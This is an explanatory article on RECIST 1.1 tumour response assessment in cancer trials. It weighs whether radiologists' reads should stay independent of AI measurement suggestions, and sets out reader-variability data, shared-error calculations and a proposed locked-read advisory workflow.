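# Advisory-only AI in tumour response assessment: independent reads, adjudication and the pull of AI suggestions

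## How tumour response is classified and who decides

Tumour response assessment uses repeated scans to judge whether a cancer treatment is working. A radiologist measures some of the patient's tumours before treatment, measures them again every few weeks or months, and assigns a response category: complete response, partial response, stable disease or progressive disease. The standard rules in trials of drugs against solid tumours are the Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours, version 1.1 (RECIST 1.1). Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now propose the measurements or the category, and specialists disagree about whether human readers should see those proposals before making their own assessments.

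A patient's response category bears on whether their treatment continues. *Comparison of the RECIST 1.0 and RECIST 1.1* notes that the choice of the next cancer treatment usually depends on how the tumours have changed on the scans. In a trial, the same categories are used to calculate two results. The response rate is the share of patients who reach a complete or partial response, and progression-free survival is the time until a patient's disease progresses or the patient dies. Both stand in for overall survival, which takes long and costly follow-up to measure, as *ESR Essentials* (Zamboni, Cappello and colleagues, 2024) explains. *A call for objectivity* (Ruchalski, Anaokar and colleagues, 2024) reports that trials seeking regulatory approval for a drug increasingly rely on progression-free survival, but that its value as a stand-in for overall survival is disputed.

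### The RECIST 1.1 rules

*New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours* (Eisenhauer, Therasse and colleagues, 2009) sets out the rules. Assessment begins with a baseline scan, no more than four weeks before treatment starts. The reader first sorts the tumours into measurable and non-measurable. On a CT scan with slices of 5 mm or less, a tumour is measurable if its longest diameter is at least 10 mm. A lymph node must measure at least 15 mm across its short axis, because healthy nodes also show up on scans and only enlarged ones count as abnormal.

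The reader chooses up to five target lesions from the measurable tumours, with no more than two in any one organ. The targets should be large, represent all the organs involved, and be suitable for repeated measurement. These aims can conflict. A stomach tumour may be the largest lesion but a poor target, because its apparent size varies with how full the stomach is, and the reader may do better to choose a smaller lymph node nearby. The reader records all remaining disease as non-target and checks it at every scan, but need not measure it. The earlier version of RECIST allowed ten targets, but the working group halved the number after analysing data from more than 6,500 patients and finding that little information was lost.

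The reader then calculates the sum of diameters by adding up the longest diameter of each ordinary target tumour and the short axis of each target node. At every later scan, the reader measures the same lesions again and recalculates the sum. A lesion that has vanished counts as 0 mm, and one that is still faintly visible but too small to measure counts as 5 mm. The smallest sum recorded so far is the nadir, which can be the baseline sum.

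| Category for target lesions | Requirement | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | All target lesions gone, and every node under 10 mm in short axis | None |
| Partial response | Sum down by at least 30% | Baseline |
| Progressive disease | Sum up by at least 20% and by at least 5 mm | Nadir |
| Stable disease | Too little shrinkage for partial response and too little growth for progression | Baseline for shrinkage, nadir for growth |

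The 5 mm requirement protects patients whose tumours have become very small. If the nadir sum is 15 mm, a 20% rise is only 3 mm, which is within measurement error. From that nadir, the sum must reach 20 mm under RECIST 1.1 before the reader can declare progression on the target lesions.

A reader also declares progression if non-target disease has unequivocally worsened or a new tumour has appeared, even if the sum of the target lesions' diameters has shrunk. Under the guideline, the worsening of non-target disease should be roughly comparable to a 20% increase in diameter, which for a sphere means about 73% more volume (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). The guideline sets no minimum size for new lesions, but the finding must be unequivocal. If a small spot is doubtful, treatment can continue until the next scan. If that scan confirms a tumour, progression is dated to the scan that first showed the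 spot.

In trials without a control group where response is the main result, a complete or partial response counts only if a second assessment, generally four weeks later, confirms it. Randomised trials do not need this step because measurement error affects the control group too.

### A worked example

A patient's target lesions might add up to 100 mm at baseline and shrink to a nadir of 50 mm on treatment. From then on, any sum of 70 mm or less meets the test for partial response, and any sum of 60 mm or more meets the test for progression.

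Suppose the sum on the next scan is 59 mm. That is 41% below baseline and 18% above the nadir, so the category is still partial response. At 61 mm, the sum is 39% below baseline but 22% above the nadir, so the category is progressive disease. A difference of 2 mm, or an average of 0.4 mm per lesion if there are five, moves the patient from the second-best category to the worst. The patient skips stable disease because a sum between 60 and 70 mm meets the thresholds for both partial response and progression, and progression takes precedence.

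The choice between 59 mm and 61 mm affects progression-free survival but not the response rate. The scan at 50 mm has already settled this patient's best response, subject to any confirmation that the protocol requires. Progression-free survival ends on the date of this scan if the reading is 61 mm, but continues at least until the next scan if it is 59 mm.

Zamboni and colleagues describe a real case that followed the same pattern. A 58-year-old woman with colorectal cancer in the liver and lungs had four target lesions. After three months of chemotherapy, the sum of their diameters had fallen by 28%, two percentage points short of a partial response, so she had stable disease. At six months the fall was 45.6%, a partial response. At nine months the sum was 63.4% above its lowest value, so she had progressive disease, although this works out to a sum still about 11% smaller than at the start.

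### How far readers differ, and why

Two competent radiologists who assess the same scans often record different sums, and sometimes different categories. *Assessing the reliability of Response Evaluation Criteria In Solid Tumors (RECIST)* (Smesseim, Bucho and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey of the problem, reviewed 88 studies, half of them with 50 patients or fewer. The studies measured disagreement in incompatible ways, so their results could not be combined into one figure. The usual statistic for agreement on categories is kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappas for RECIST categories in the reviewed studies include 0.53 in a group of patients with breast or colorectal cancer and 0.84 among expert readers of liver cancer scans. But kappa depends on how many categories a study used and how common each was, so comparing these figures directly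 is risky.

According to the review, when two categories are equally common, a kappa of 0.6 means the readers disagree on about two patients in ten. Only one reader can be right in each disagreement, so roughly one patient in ten ends up in the wrong category.

**Choice of lesions.** All ten studies in the review that examined lesion selection found it contributed to disagreement. In one, three radiologists independently chose target lesions in patients with colorectal cancer. All three picked the same lesion in only 33% of cases, and 39% of the chosen lesions were picked by only one reader. In another study, of 41 women with breast cancer, two readers agreed on the response in 76% of patients when they had picked the same targets and in 19% when they had not.

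A later, larger study supported the same conclusion. Christiane Kuhl of University Hospital Aachen and colleagues had at least three of five radiologists independently assess each of 316 patients, who had nearly 1,000 CT scans in total. As the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported, the readers chose the same set of target lesions in 40.5% of patients. They agreed about progression in 97.7% of those patients, but in only 55.3% of the rest. For the full set of response categories, Ruchalski and colleagues give the study's corresponding kappas as 0.97 and 0.58.

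Lesion choice may not explain all of that gap. A patient with two tumours gives readers fewer lesions to choose from than a patient with thirty, but is also easier to assess in other ways. Smesseim and colleagues, however, describe a comparison of local and central readers on 179 lung cancer patients in which disagreements were more frequent when both sides had chosen the same targets. Most of those disagreements were about new lesions, so choosing targets more carefully would not have prevented them.

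**Measurement.** Readers who agree on which lesion to measure may still disagree about where it ends. *Deep Learning Quality Control for RECIST-Oriented Assessment* (Ibrahim, Hammad and colleagues, 2026) compared the largest and smallest diameters from four outlines by independent readers for each of 463 tumours. The two differed by more than 20% in 46.7% of all the tumours and in 61.3% of those measuring 10 to 34 mm. This is a strict test because it uses the most extreme pair out of four, and it looks at only one scan at a time. A reader who always draws generous outlines would score badly on it but could still get the percentage change between scans right. Even so, the 2 mm in the worked example looks small compared with these differences.

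Some of the variation comes from the scans rather than the readers. In one study in the review, 30 lung cancer patients had two CT scans within 15 minutes of each other, too short a time for their tumours to grow or shrink. Most of the measured changes were within 10%, but they ranged from a 23% decrease to a 31% increase.

Agreement between readers depends a good deal on the type of tumour. Pancreatic cancer has blurred edges on CT. In *Image registration improves inter-reader agreement of objective response in CT assessment*, Heiselman, Horvat and colleagues (2026) asked two junior and two senior radiologists to assess 30 patients before and after treatment. Their agreement on the RECIST category was poor, with a kappa of 0.23 across all four readers. The senior pair reached 0.37 and the junior pair 0.0, no better than chance. The team then tried software that aligns the two scans and carries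 each reader's outline of the tumour from the first to the second. When they applied the same percentage cut-offs to the change in volume, kappa rose to 0.81.

Part of that gain in agreement comes from the study's design. The readers no longer outlined the tumour on the second scan, so they had one fewer occasion to differ, and they all relied on the same algorithm. Readers can agree on a wrong answer, though the team cites earlier work in which the software's estimates tracked survival better than RECIST did. The wider literature also suggests that computer-assisted measurement improves consistency. In the review by Smesseim and colleagues, 18 of 19 studies comparing manual measurement with semi-automatic tools found more disagreement with the manual method.

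New and non-target lesions are the parts of RECIST that rest on a reader's judgement, with no measurement to check it. According to Ruchalski and colleagues, new lesions account for up to half of the disagreements between readers in cancer trials, and 28% of patients in one large trial database progressed through non-target disease alone. Their paper describes a woman with breast cancer whose scan at week 40 showed a new 7 mm spot in the liver. The reader thought it suspicious but not definite. Eight weeks later it measured 14 mm, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A bolder reader would have called progression at week 40, though a cautious one would have been right to wait. The guideline's back-dating rule is meant to give both readers the same progression date, but Ruchalski and colleagues suspect that readers apply it inconsistently.

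### Who decides in a trial

The first assessment usually takes place at the treating hospital. The site investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial there, uses it to decide whether the patient stays on the drug. This doctor knows the patient and may know or guess which treatment the patient is receiving.

Many trials therefore add blinded independent central review, in which readers outside the treating hospitals assess the scans without knowing the treatment. Eisenhauer and colleagues recommended independent review of all claimed responses when response is the main result and important decisions about a drug depend on it. Often, two central readers each carry out a full read, meaning a complete assessment of a patient's scans, and an adjudicator decides if their conclusions differ. Ruchalski and colleagues describe this arrangement as a common way to offset individual error in trials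 that support drug approval.

Local and central readers sometimes disagree. Smesseim and colleagues summarise a trial of 170 kidney cancer patients in which the kappa between local and central assessments was 0.53. Central readers found progression in 22.5% of patients and local readers in 18.6%, and local measurements of tumour change tended to be about 7.5 percentage points more favourable.

Some trials also convene a clinical review panel, a group of clinicians who combine the radiology result with other data about the patient and make the final decision. This helps because RECIST 1.1 calls for some evidence that a central radiologist cannot get from images alone. If a patient's blood tumour markers were raised at the outset, they must return to normal before anyone can declare a complete response. Fluid that builds up around the lungs during treatment may be a sign of cancer or a side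 effect of the drug, and a laboratory examination of its cells can show which.

The panel's decision can also depend on something other than the radiologist's response category. A patient may become too ill to continue treatment even though the tumours have not grown. Eisenhauer and colleagues call this symptomatic deterioration. They class it as a reason to stop treatment, not a response category, and ask investigators to keep looking for objective progression afterwards.

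### Who decides in routine care

Outside trials, a single radiologist usually reads and reports the scan, without an adjudicator. The oncologist weighs the report together with symptoms, blood tests, side effects and the patient's wishes. Difficult cases go to a tumour board, a regular meeting where radiologists, oncologists, surgeons and other specialists discuss what to do.

RECIST 1.1 was not intended to guide treatment decisions unless the treating oncologist judged it appropriate. But oncologists increasingly rely on RECIST-based measurements in daily patient management, according to *A European Society of Oncologic Imaging (ESOI) survey on the radiological assessment*, and Zamboni and colleagues endorse the criteria as a framework for consistent clinical reporting. Results also depend on who applies the criteria. In a small lung cancer study included in the review by Smesseim and colleagues,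 the kappa between oncologists and a radiologist was only 0.34.

A single reader's error therefore goes through fewer checks than in a trial, but the category also has less influence on treatment. An oncologist who reads that the sum has risen by 22% can examine the patient, wait six weeks and scan again. That is harder to do under a trial protocol that ends treatment at progression.

### What an AI suggestion can be

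An AI suggestion is a lesion outline, measurement or response category that software proposes to a human reader. At baseline, software can also propose which tumours to follow. *Reproducing RECIST lesion selection via machine learning* concerns systems that imitate how radiologists choose these targets. AuntMinnie reports that Jacob Sosna of Hadassah Medical Center, in an editorial on the Kuhl study, raised the possibility that an algorithm could make that choice uniform. On later scans, software can find the same lesions, outline them, calculate and add up their diameters, and mark a possible new tumour. It can then apply the thresholds and display a response category. In 2009, Eisenhauer and colleagues already accepted tools that calculate the longest diameter from an outline, and said that these might reduce variability.

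The difference between proposing a lesion's outline and proposing a response category is smaller than it appears, because the category for the target lesions is calculated from their diameters. A reader who accepts five proposed diameters has in effect accepted the proposed category for those lesions. A proposal about which lesions to follow has even more influence, because it determines what every later read of that patient will measure.

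Software can also assess a measurement without proposing one. Ibrahim and colleagues built a system that estimates how much readers are likely to disagree about a tumour, so that a doubtful measurement can go to a second reader or the tumour board. The system is at an early stage; the team tested it on 77 tumours from the original collection and only 21 from elsewhere.

In an advisory-only arrangement, none of these outputs becomes the recorded result unless a human separately decides that it should. The person who signs is therefore formally responsible, but the suggestion may still have influenced them. Two well-known tendencies affect how much.

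Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to a value already seen. A radiologist who sees that a colleague measured a tumour at 31 mm last time may place the callipers with that number in mind, and an algorithm's measurement can have the same effect. The reader still examines the tumour, but starts from the suggested value and may adjust too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself. A reader might accept a tumour outline that includes healthy liver because the software is usually right, or might search the lungs less thoroughly because the software has marked nothing there. If the reader misses a new tumour as a result, the error is harder to notice than a bad outline because there is no wrong measurement to find.

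The two can occur together, and it is often impossible to tell from the final record alone which occurred. In the worked example, suppose a radiologist would have measured 59 mm on her own, but she sees a suggestion of 62 mm and settles on 61 mm. Her figure is reasonable and well within the range that other radiologists might have produced from the same scan. But it means the patient is now classified as having progressive disease, and nothing in the recorded sum would give a colleague reason to question it.

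## The case for keeping human reads independent of AI

In many drug trials, the radiologist who moved from 59 mm to 61 mm would be one of two readers. Suppose the second reader, working without AI, would have measured 64 mm. Her unaided 59 mm means partial response and his 64 mm means progressive disease, so an adjudicator would review the case. Now suppose both readers see the software's suggestion of 62 mm and settle on 61 mm and 63 mm. Both measurements mean progressive disease, so the trial records that category without adjudication.

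Even if the patient really had progressed, the disagreement was a sign that the case was close, and the shared suggestion removed that disagreement. This is the main worry behind the proposal to keep human reads independent of AI, in which the two readers and the adjudicator all decide without AI output. The software assesses the same scans separately, and people consult its result afterwards as advice.

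### Why trials already restrict what readers know

Trials already withhold several kinds of information from the people who read scans. The US Food and Drug Administration explains why in *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018), its non-binding guidance for companies seeking drug approval.

One reason is that in an open-label trial, where doctors and patients know who is receiving which drug, how well a patient seems may bias the way a doctor at the treating hospital reads the scan. The FDA considers that central reading by fully blinded readers can make the results of such trials much more credible, but that local reads may be enough if the measurement is routine, readers rarely differ on it and the trial's design controls bias.

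The FDA regards blinding to treatment as almost always critical. It also expects most trials with an imaging endpoint to withhold each patient's clinical data from the readers, and advises that in some diseases readers should not know the date of a scan or the results of earlier reads. Reader training should not teach them to recognise image features that would reveal the treatment.

Much of this hidden information is accurate, and some of it would help the reader. For example, a rising tumour marker in the blood makes progression more likely, so a reader who knew about it might well be right more often. Trials usually withhold such information anyway, because it may bias the reader and the scan would no longer count as separate evidence. Supporters of independent reads argue that an AI suggestion that is usually right can likewise make a read less useful as a check.

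The comparison is limited because knowledge of the treatment can favour one arm of a trial, whereas software that has no information about the treatment will often affect both arms alike. But if a drug changed how tumours look on a scan in a way that the software misreads, the software's errors would be concentrated in one arm.

The FDA also asks companies to describe the reading process in advance, either in the trial protocol or in a separate document called an imaging charter. The charter should state whether readers work independently, who else may be present and what role they play. It should describe any clinical information readers receive and any software used, including software that calculates progression automatically. It should also explain how the trial reaches a final result when readers disagree.

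The FDA accepts computer-assisted reading if the charter describes it, the records show what the reader and the tool each contributed, and all readers at a facility have the same tool. It also suggests that blinded external readers check a sample of the computer's analyses for systematic errors. It does not require readers to decide before they see a tool's output, so the argument for independent reads extends the FDA's reasoning beyond what the agency has asked for.

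### How two readers come to share an error

If both readers make the same mistake, their reads agree and the case does not go to an adjudicator. Readers who work separately will sometimes make the same mistake by coincidence, but showing them both an AI suggestion gives their mistakes a common source.

A short calculation shows how often both readers might adopt the same wrong suggestion. Let *e* be the fraction of patients for whom the software proposes a wrong response category, and *f* the probability that a reader who sees a wrong suggestion adopts it. If each reader decides independently whether to adopt it, both make the same error in a fraction *e* × *f*² of all patients. If the same suggestions always persuade both readers or neither, the fraction is *e* × *f*.

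Take *e* = 0.10 as an illustration. For *f*, take 0.34, roughly the rate at which radiologists followed deliberately altered advice in a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Agreed errors then affect between 0.10 × 0.34² = 1.2% and 0.10 × 0.34 = 3.4% of patients. In a trial of 1,000 patients, the software would be wrong about 100 of them, who would divide as follows (rounded to whole patients):

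| Outcome when the suggestion is wrong | Readers follow independently | Readers always follow together |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the error, so there is no adjudication | 12 | 34 |
| One adopts it, so an adjudicator may decide | 45 | 0 |
| Neither adopts it | 44 | 66 |

The true figure probably lies between the two columns, because some wrong suggestions are more convincing than others. If half of them are easy to spot and each reader follows 8% of those, while the other half are subtle and each reader follows 60%, each reader still follows 34% on average. Both readers then adopt the error in 0.6% of the easy cases and 36% of the subtle ones, or about 18% overall. Agreed errors rise from 1.2% to 1.8% of all patients, even though the readers never conferred.

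*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the general formula for this effect in its analysis of how a reader and a cancer-detection program work together. The probability that both miss a cancer is the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance term. The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases, and zero if their failures are unrelated. The same formula applies to two human readers, with or without software.

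The adjudicator also needs to be kept from seeing the AI suggestion. In the middle column of the table, 45 patients had only one reader who followed the software. If the adjudicator sees the suggestion and follows it 34% of the time, about 15 of those patients end up in the wrong category, and errors from this source rise from 12 to 27 per 1,000. Some trials could instead take a majority vote among three readers. *Image Interpretations Variability and Bias*, a set of slides presenting the personal views of Zalkikar, an FDA statistician, lists this option. If all three readers have seen the same AI output, errors from this source are again 27 per 1,000.

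Adjudication is also limited. The adjudicator generally chooses one of the two existing reads without making new measurements, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Is basing drug efficacy on the site read risky business?*. If both readers accept the same wrong diameter from the software but disagree about a possible new lesion, the adjudicator has to choose between two reads that both contain the wrong diameter.

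### Comparison with two unaided readers

If two unaided readers each misclassify 10% of patients and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of patients (0.10 × 0.10). They may choose different wrong categories, which would trigger adjudication, so at most 1% of patients would have an agreed error. By comparison, agreed errors of 1.2% to 3.4% from the software alone look serious.

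Human errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because some patients are hard for everyone. Suppose that a fifth of patients are hard, and that each reader is wrong about 40% of these and 2.5% of the rest. Each reader's overall error rate is still 10%, but both readers are now wrong about the same 3.3% of patients, close to the upper estimate for AI. AI may not help with these patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing the errors that clinicians and AI have in common, cites evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

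Correct suggestions also remove errors that readers would otherwise have made. The table below compares three situations, assuming that the software and each unaided reader are wrong about 10% of patients and that their errors are independent. In the aided columns, readers adopt 34% of wrong suggestions. These columns differ in how often a reader who would have been wrong accepts a correct suggestion. The adjudicator works without AI and chooses wrongly in 10% of disagreements between readers. For simplicity, two wrong reads always count as agreement.

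| Result | Unaided | Readers accept 34% of needed corrections | Readers accept 80% of needed corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader's error rate | 10% | 10% | 5.9% |
| Both readers wrong | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| One reader right, one wrong | 18% | 15.9% | 8.4% |
| Final errors after adjudication | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.5% |

If readers follow the AI's good and bad advice equally often, each reader is as accurate as before, but the number of errors they agree on doubles. A study that tested readers one at a time would find no harm.

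In the last column, readers are good at recognising helpful advice, and their individual error rate falls by about two fifths, but agreed errors still rise from 1.0% to 1.7%. The aided trial has slightly fewer errors in total, but about two thirds of them never reach an adjudicator, compared with about a third in the unaided trial.

The shared-error argument shows that two readers can each improve with AI and still be weaker as a pair, and that their agreement becomes less informative. It does not show that aided trials produce worse results, because that depends on how well readers tell good suggestions from bad ones and on how good the adjudicator is.

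AI suggestions may also make readers' errors less random. Two people with different habits will sometimes err in opposite directions, so some of their errors cancel out over a whole trial. If software regularly misses the faint edge of a shrinking tumour, it exaggerates shrinkage in many patients, and so does every reader who follows it.

### Disagreement as information

Without AI, central readers often disagree. Applied Clinical Trials' *Discordance between BICR readers* (BICR is blinded independent central review) reports on 40 cancer trials with 12,299 patients. The two readers differed on a patient's best overall response in 23% of cases.

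Those disagreements add time and expense, but they are also informative. The FDA notes that the adjudication rate can indicate how subjective an imaging result is, and that people may need to know the rate to interpret the trial. If AI suggestions lowered the rate from 23% to 10%, the drop alone would not show whether readers had become more accurate or had adopted the same errors. Zalkikar writes that in diagnostic imaging, a lack of variation between readers may cast doubt on their independence. Zalkikar does not extend this point to treatment trials, where variation between readers causes its own problems, including doubts about whether the drug works.

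Breast screening provides direct evidence that seeing one assessment can make a second reader less likely to disagree with it. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for tests, and a third reader or a group settles any disagreement. Sometimes the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and sometimes the software hides it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements in 1,119,191 women at 43 centres.

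Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also recalled 74.7% when the first reader's decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. Among those the first reader had not recalled, the second reader recalled about 2.3% whether or not the decision was visible. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but not decisions against recall.

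Across all women whom the first reader recalled, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases when blinded and 33.0% when not. If visibility caused the whole gap, about 2,200 of the 39,407 women in the unblinded group missed a further review they would otherwise have received.

The effect on accuracy was modest. Of the women finally recalled, 22.1% had cancer under blinded reading and 20.6% under unblinded reading. Both arrangements found about the same share of cancers (82.4% and 82.6%). The study was observational, and differences between centres may explain part of the result, because first readers also recalled slightly fewer women in the blinded group, although they had no earlier decision to copy. The pattern was similar at the six centres that used both arrangements.

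Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch comparison with a larger effect, in which double reading detected 83% of cancers when blinded and 76% when unblinded. That programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, so a second reader who deferred to a colleague could directly cause a missed cancer. Drug trials are closer to the English system because they send disagreements to an adjudicator.

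A second read can be valuable when it is independent of the first. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers detected 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms. Second readers, who could not see those decisions, found another 82. They also recalled 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer, as usually happens when an extra read is added without adjudication.

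All these readers were responding to colleagues and deciding whether to recall a woman, not measuring a tumour. People may trust software more or less than they trust each other. The screening data suggest that seeing another opinion can prevent a disagreement from reaching review, but they provide no reliable estimate of how often AI would have this effect under RECIST.

Keeping AI separate also leaves it available as a check on the readers. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients assessed by two unaided readers with independent errors, both readers are wrong about 10 patients, and adjudication will not catch those mistakes if they chose the same wrong category. Software with an independent 10% error rate would disagree with them in about 9 of the 10. It would also disagree in 81 of the 810 patients whom both readers had classified correctly. A trial would have to review 90 patients to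 find 9 errors, and would find fewer if the software tended to be wrong on the same hard cases. Once both readers have seen the software's suggestion, its agreement with them is much weaker evidence that they are right.

### Testing AI against reads it has influenced

Independent reads are also needed to test the software. In some kinds of imaging, researchers can check software against later findings. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used two years of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. RECIST categories have no equivalent check. A biopsy can show that a new spot is cancer, but no laboratory test can show that the sum of five diameters was 59 mm rather than 61 mm. According to the Applied Clinical Trials article on site reads, there is no established truth against which to compare the readers.

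The usual substitute for a known correct answer is the judgement of expert readers. If they have seen the AI's answers, the software is partly being compared with itself. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of patients and an expert reading without it would be right in every patient. If the expert adopts 34% of the wrong suggestions, the two will disagree in only 6.6% of patients, so the software's measured error rate falls by about a third even though the software has not improved.

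*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* tested commercial AI on X-rays of dogs and cats, and defined the correct answer as the majority opinion of a group that included the AI. A commentary on the study objects that this is circular, because the tool helped decide whether its own answers were right. An expert who sees the AI's suggestion before reading introduces a weaker version of the same problem that is harder to detect, because the AI is not listed among those who set the correct answer.

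The measured benefit of AI help can depend considerably on the reference standard. In an experiment reported in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people labelled 50 medical images with and without AI help. Against the labels that came with the images, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help. Seeing the AI output corrected 184 wrong decisions and made 59 right ones wrong, about three to one. Against an independent radiologist standard, on the 27 unambiguous images, the AI helped in 61 decisions and harmed 40, about three to two.

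The apparent benefit of AI help shrank when the researchers replaced the original labels with an independent reference. Part of that change may come from using fewer images, and the experiment does not show that AI had influenced the original labels.

Researchers in other fields treat independence from AI as an ordinary part of study design. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedic AI studies, asks researchers to state whether the people who set the reference standard could see the AI's results. The FDA's suggestion that blinded external readers check a sample of computer analyses serves a similar purpose. The check would lose much of its value if those readers could see the computer's figures.

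Reads influenced by AI can also affect later software. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI suggestions, describes a cycle in which people and AI jointly produce the data used to train the next generation of systems. If one version of a program draws tumour outlines too large and readers leave many of them unchanged, developers may train the next version on those outlines. Tests against the same archive would then count the oversized outlines as accurate.

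This argument does not require every read to be independent. A trial could show AI output during most reads and keep a random sample unaided, which would cost less and still provide a standard. The sample would have to be large enough to reveal rare errors, and the trial would need to renew it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* says that sites need a reference standard to run its proposed audit, and that repeating the audit after every change is hardest where vendors update their software often. Only the shared-error argument gives a reason to withhold AI output from both readers of every patient.

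### What human readers already share

One objection is that human reads were never fully independent. Both readers look at the same scans, so a badly timed contrast injection can mislead them both. They learn the criteria from the same training materials and may misunderstand a rule in the same way. The FDA itself recommends consistent training and a common set of tools. In the terms used by Strigini and colleagues, the covariance between two readers is probably above zero even without AI. It is fair to ask why one more shared influence should matter.

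Training and AI suggestions give readers different kinds of information. Radiologists learn in training to measure a lymph node across its short axis, whereas an AI suggestion gives them a measurement for a particular node, such as 16 mm. Two radiologists with the same training can still place their callipers differently, and the difference shows that the edge of the node is unclear. If both start from 16 mm, they have less opportunity to discover that. Readers also have to share the scans, because those are the evidence they assess, but a trial can choose whether to show them AI suggestions as well.

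Measuring software makes the distinction less clear. Many radiologists use semi-automatic tools that outline a tumour once the reader has marked it. That outline is also an answer about one lesion, and two readers who accept it can share its mistakes. Yet in the research that Smesseim and colleagues reviewed, such tools nearly always reduced disagreement, and a trial that banned them would lose that consistency. Anyone who accepts these tools but rejects AI measurements needs to explain how they differ.

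The need to keep a read independent of AI could depend on how much the reader has decided before the software contributes. If a program only finds the longest diameter within a radiologist's own outline, she still chooses the tumour and judges its edge. If the program draws the outline, it sets the edge for her, though she can correct it. If it also selects the target lesions, it affects every later read. The case for independence is therefore strongest for lesion selection and proposed response categories, weaker for outlines, and weakest for simple calculation.

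## How an advisory-only workflow is set up

To keep human reads independent while still offering AI advice, a trial has to control when each person sees the software's output. In an advisory-only workflow, each radiologist first assesses the scan without AI and locks the result. The radiologist can then open the software's measurements, and may use or ignore them.

The complete workflow is a proposal, but several of its parts appear in official guidance or published studies. Sponsors rarely publish their imaging charters, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many trials already read scans this way. One of the closest published proposals comes from a working group that Friends of Cancer Research, a US advocacy organisation, formed with drug companies, AI developers and cancer researchers. The group's paper, *Leveraging AI-Enabled Tumor Assessment Tools on Radiological Images to Evaluate Treatment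 Effect* (Andrews, Arul and colleagues, 2026), suggests showing AI results to the radiologist at the treating hospital after that radiologist has read the scan. The radiologist still makes the final decision, and the group regards this as a lower-risk use of AI. Schwartz's slide presentation on the same project, *AI-Enabled Tumor Assessment Tools*, applies a similar idea to central review, where one or both readers would use AI to check their results.

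### From the first read to the amended read

In the worked example, the patient's target lesions added up to 100 mm at baseline and 50 mm at their smallest. A new scan arrives at the reading centre, and two central readers will assess it.

The software can analyse the scan at once, but the centre keeps the software's outlines, measurements and proposed category where the readers cannot open them. *Tumor metrics imaging core labs*, an introduction to the centres that process trial scans, describes AI programs that find and measure tumours, as well as programs that check scan quality and remove patients' identities. The centre can use a quality check before the read because it does not tell a reader how large a tumour is.

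Hiding the AI measurements until the reader has finished is still a proposal for routine use in drug trials. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence-enabled early intracranial volumetric response predicts systemic progression-free survival* that the central reads in CROWN, a large trial comparing two drugs for a type of lung cancer, were fully independent of all AI output. This was because the team applied the software only in an unplanned later analysis, and the trial did not use it to advise readers.

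In the advisory-only workflow, the first reader measures the target lesions, checks the non-target disease and looks for new tumours. She records a sum of 59 mm and a partial response, then locks the read. The software time-stamps that version and prevents further changes to it. The second reader, working separately, records a sum of 64 mm and progressive disease, then locks his or her own read.

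In its guidance, the FDA encourages trials to lock each read, including its measurements and response category, so that the record shows what each image contributed to the result. The display system can lock the read automatically, or the reader can trigger the lock.

The first reader now opens the advisory display. It shows a sum of 62 mm and progressive disease, with the software's outlines next to her own. The results differ only because the software measured one liver tumour as 3 mm larger than she did.

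The FDA's guidance gives the example of a computer tool that complements a reader's initial assessment. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* describes a chest X-ray study that used the same order. Six intensive care doctors first recorded whether they saw air around a collapsed lung. They then looked at the AI's heat map and recorded a final answer before moving to the next X-ray.

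The reader looks at the liver tumour again. If the software has included a nearby blood vessel in its outline, she keeps her sum of 59 mm. If she decides she missed a faint edge, she can change the sum to 61 mm and state why. The system stores both versions.

The stated reason is a proposal, but the FDA already asks for a plan to keep the original read locked and available for comparison with any reread. Its guidance also describes a method in which readers assess a patient's scans in random order, lock the results and then see the scans again in date order, with any changes highlighted in the final assessment. An advisory-only workflow has the same structure, except that the new information at the second stage is the AI output.

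An amended read depends on the reader's first answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees classified mammograms without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the same mammograms with the AI output, their own first classification and their own confidence score, and could keep or change each answer. The researchers call this setting "anchored" and do not treat the second answers as independent interpretations. Similarly, the reader who changed her measurement from 59 mm to 61 mm was revising her first answer, and she might have reached a different figure if she had seen the AI output from the start.

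### Which disagreements reach the adjudicator

Adjudication between human reads is already common, but the sponsor of an advisory-only trial must also decide which versions of the reads to compare. The FDA leaves such details to sponsors.

The table shows three possible rules applied to the patient in the example, for whom any sum of 60 mm or more means progression.

| Locked sums | Sums after AI | Compare final reads | Compare locked reads | Review any disagreement or change of category |
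|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 and 64 mm | 61 and 64 mm | No review, progression recorded | Adjudicator | Adjudicator |
| 58 and 59 mm | 61 and 59 mm | Adjudicator | No review, partial response recorded | Adjudicator |
| 58 and 59 mm | 61 and 62 mm | No review, progression recorded | No review, partial response recorded | Adjudicator |

If the trial compares only final reads, AI can still remove a disagreement, as in the top row. Independent reads were meant to prevent this. Comparing only locked reads preserves the disagreement, but then the AI cannot help with an error that both readers made on their own.

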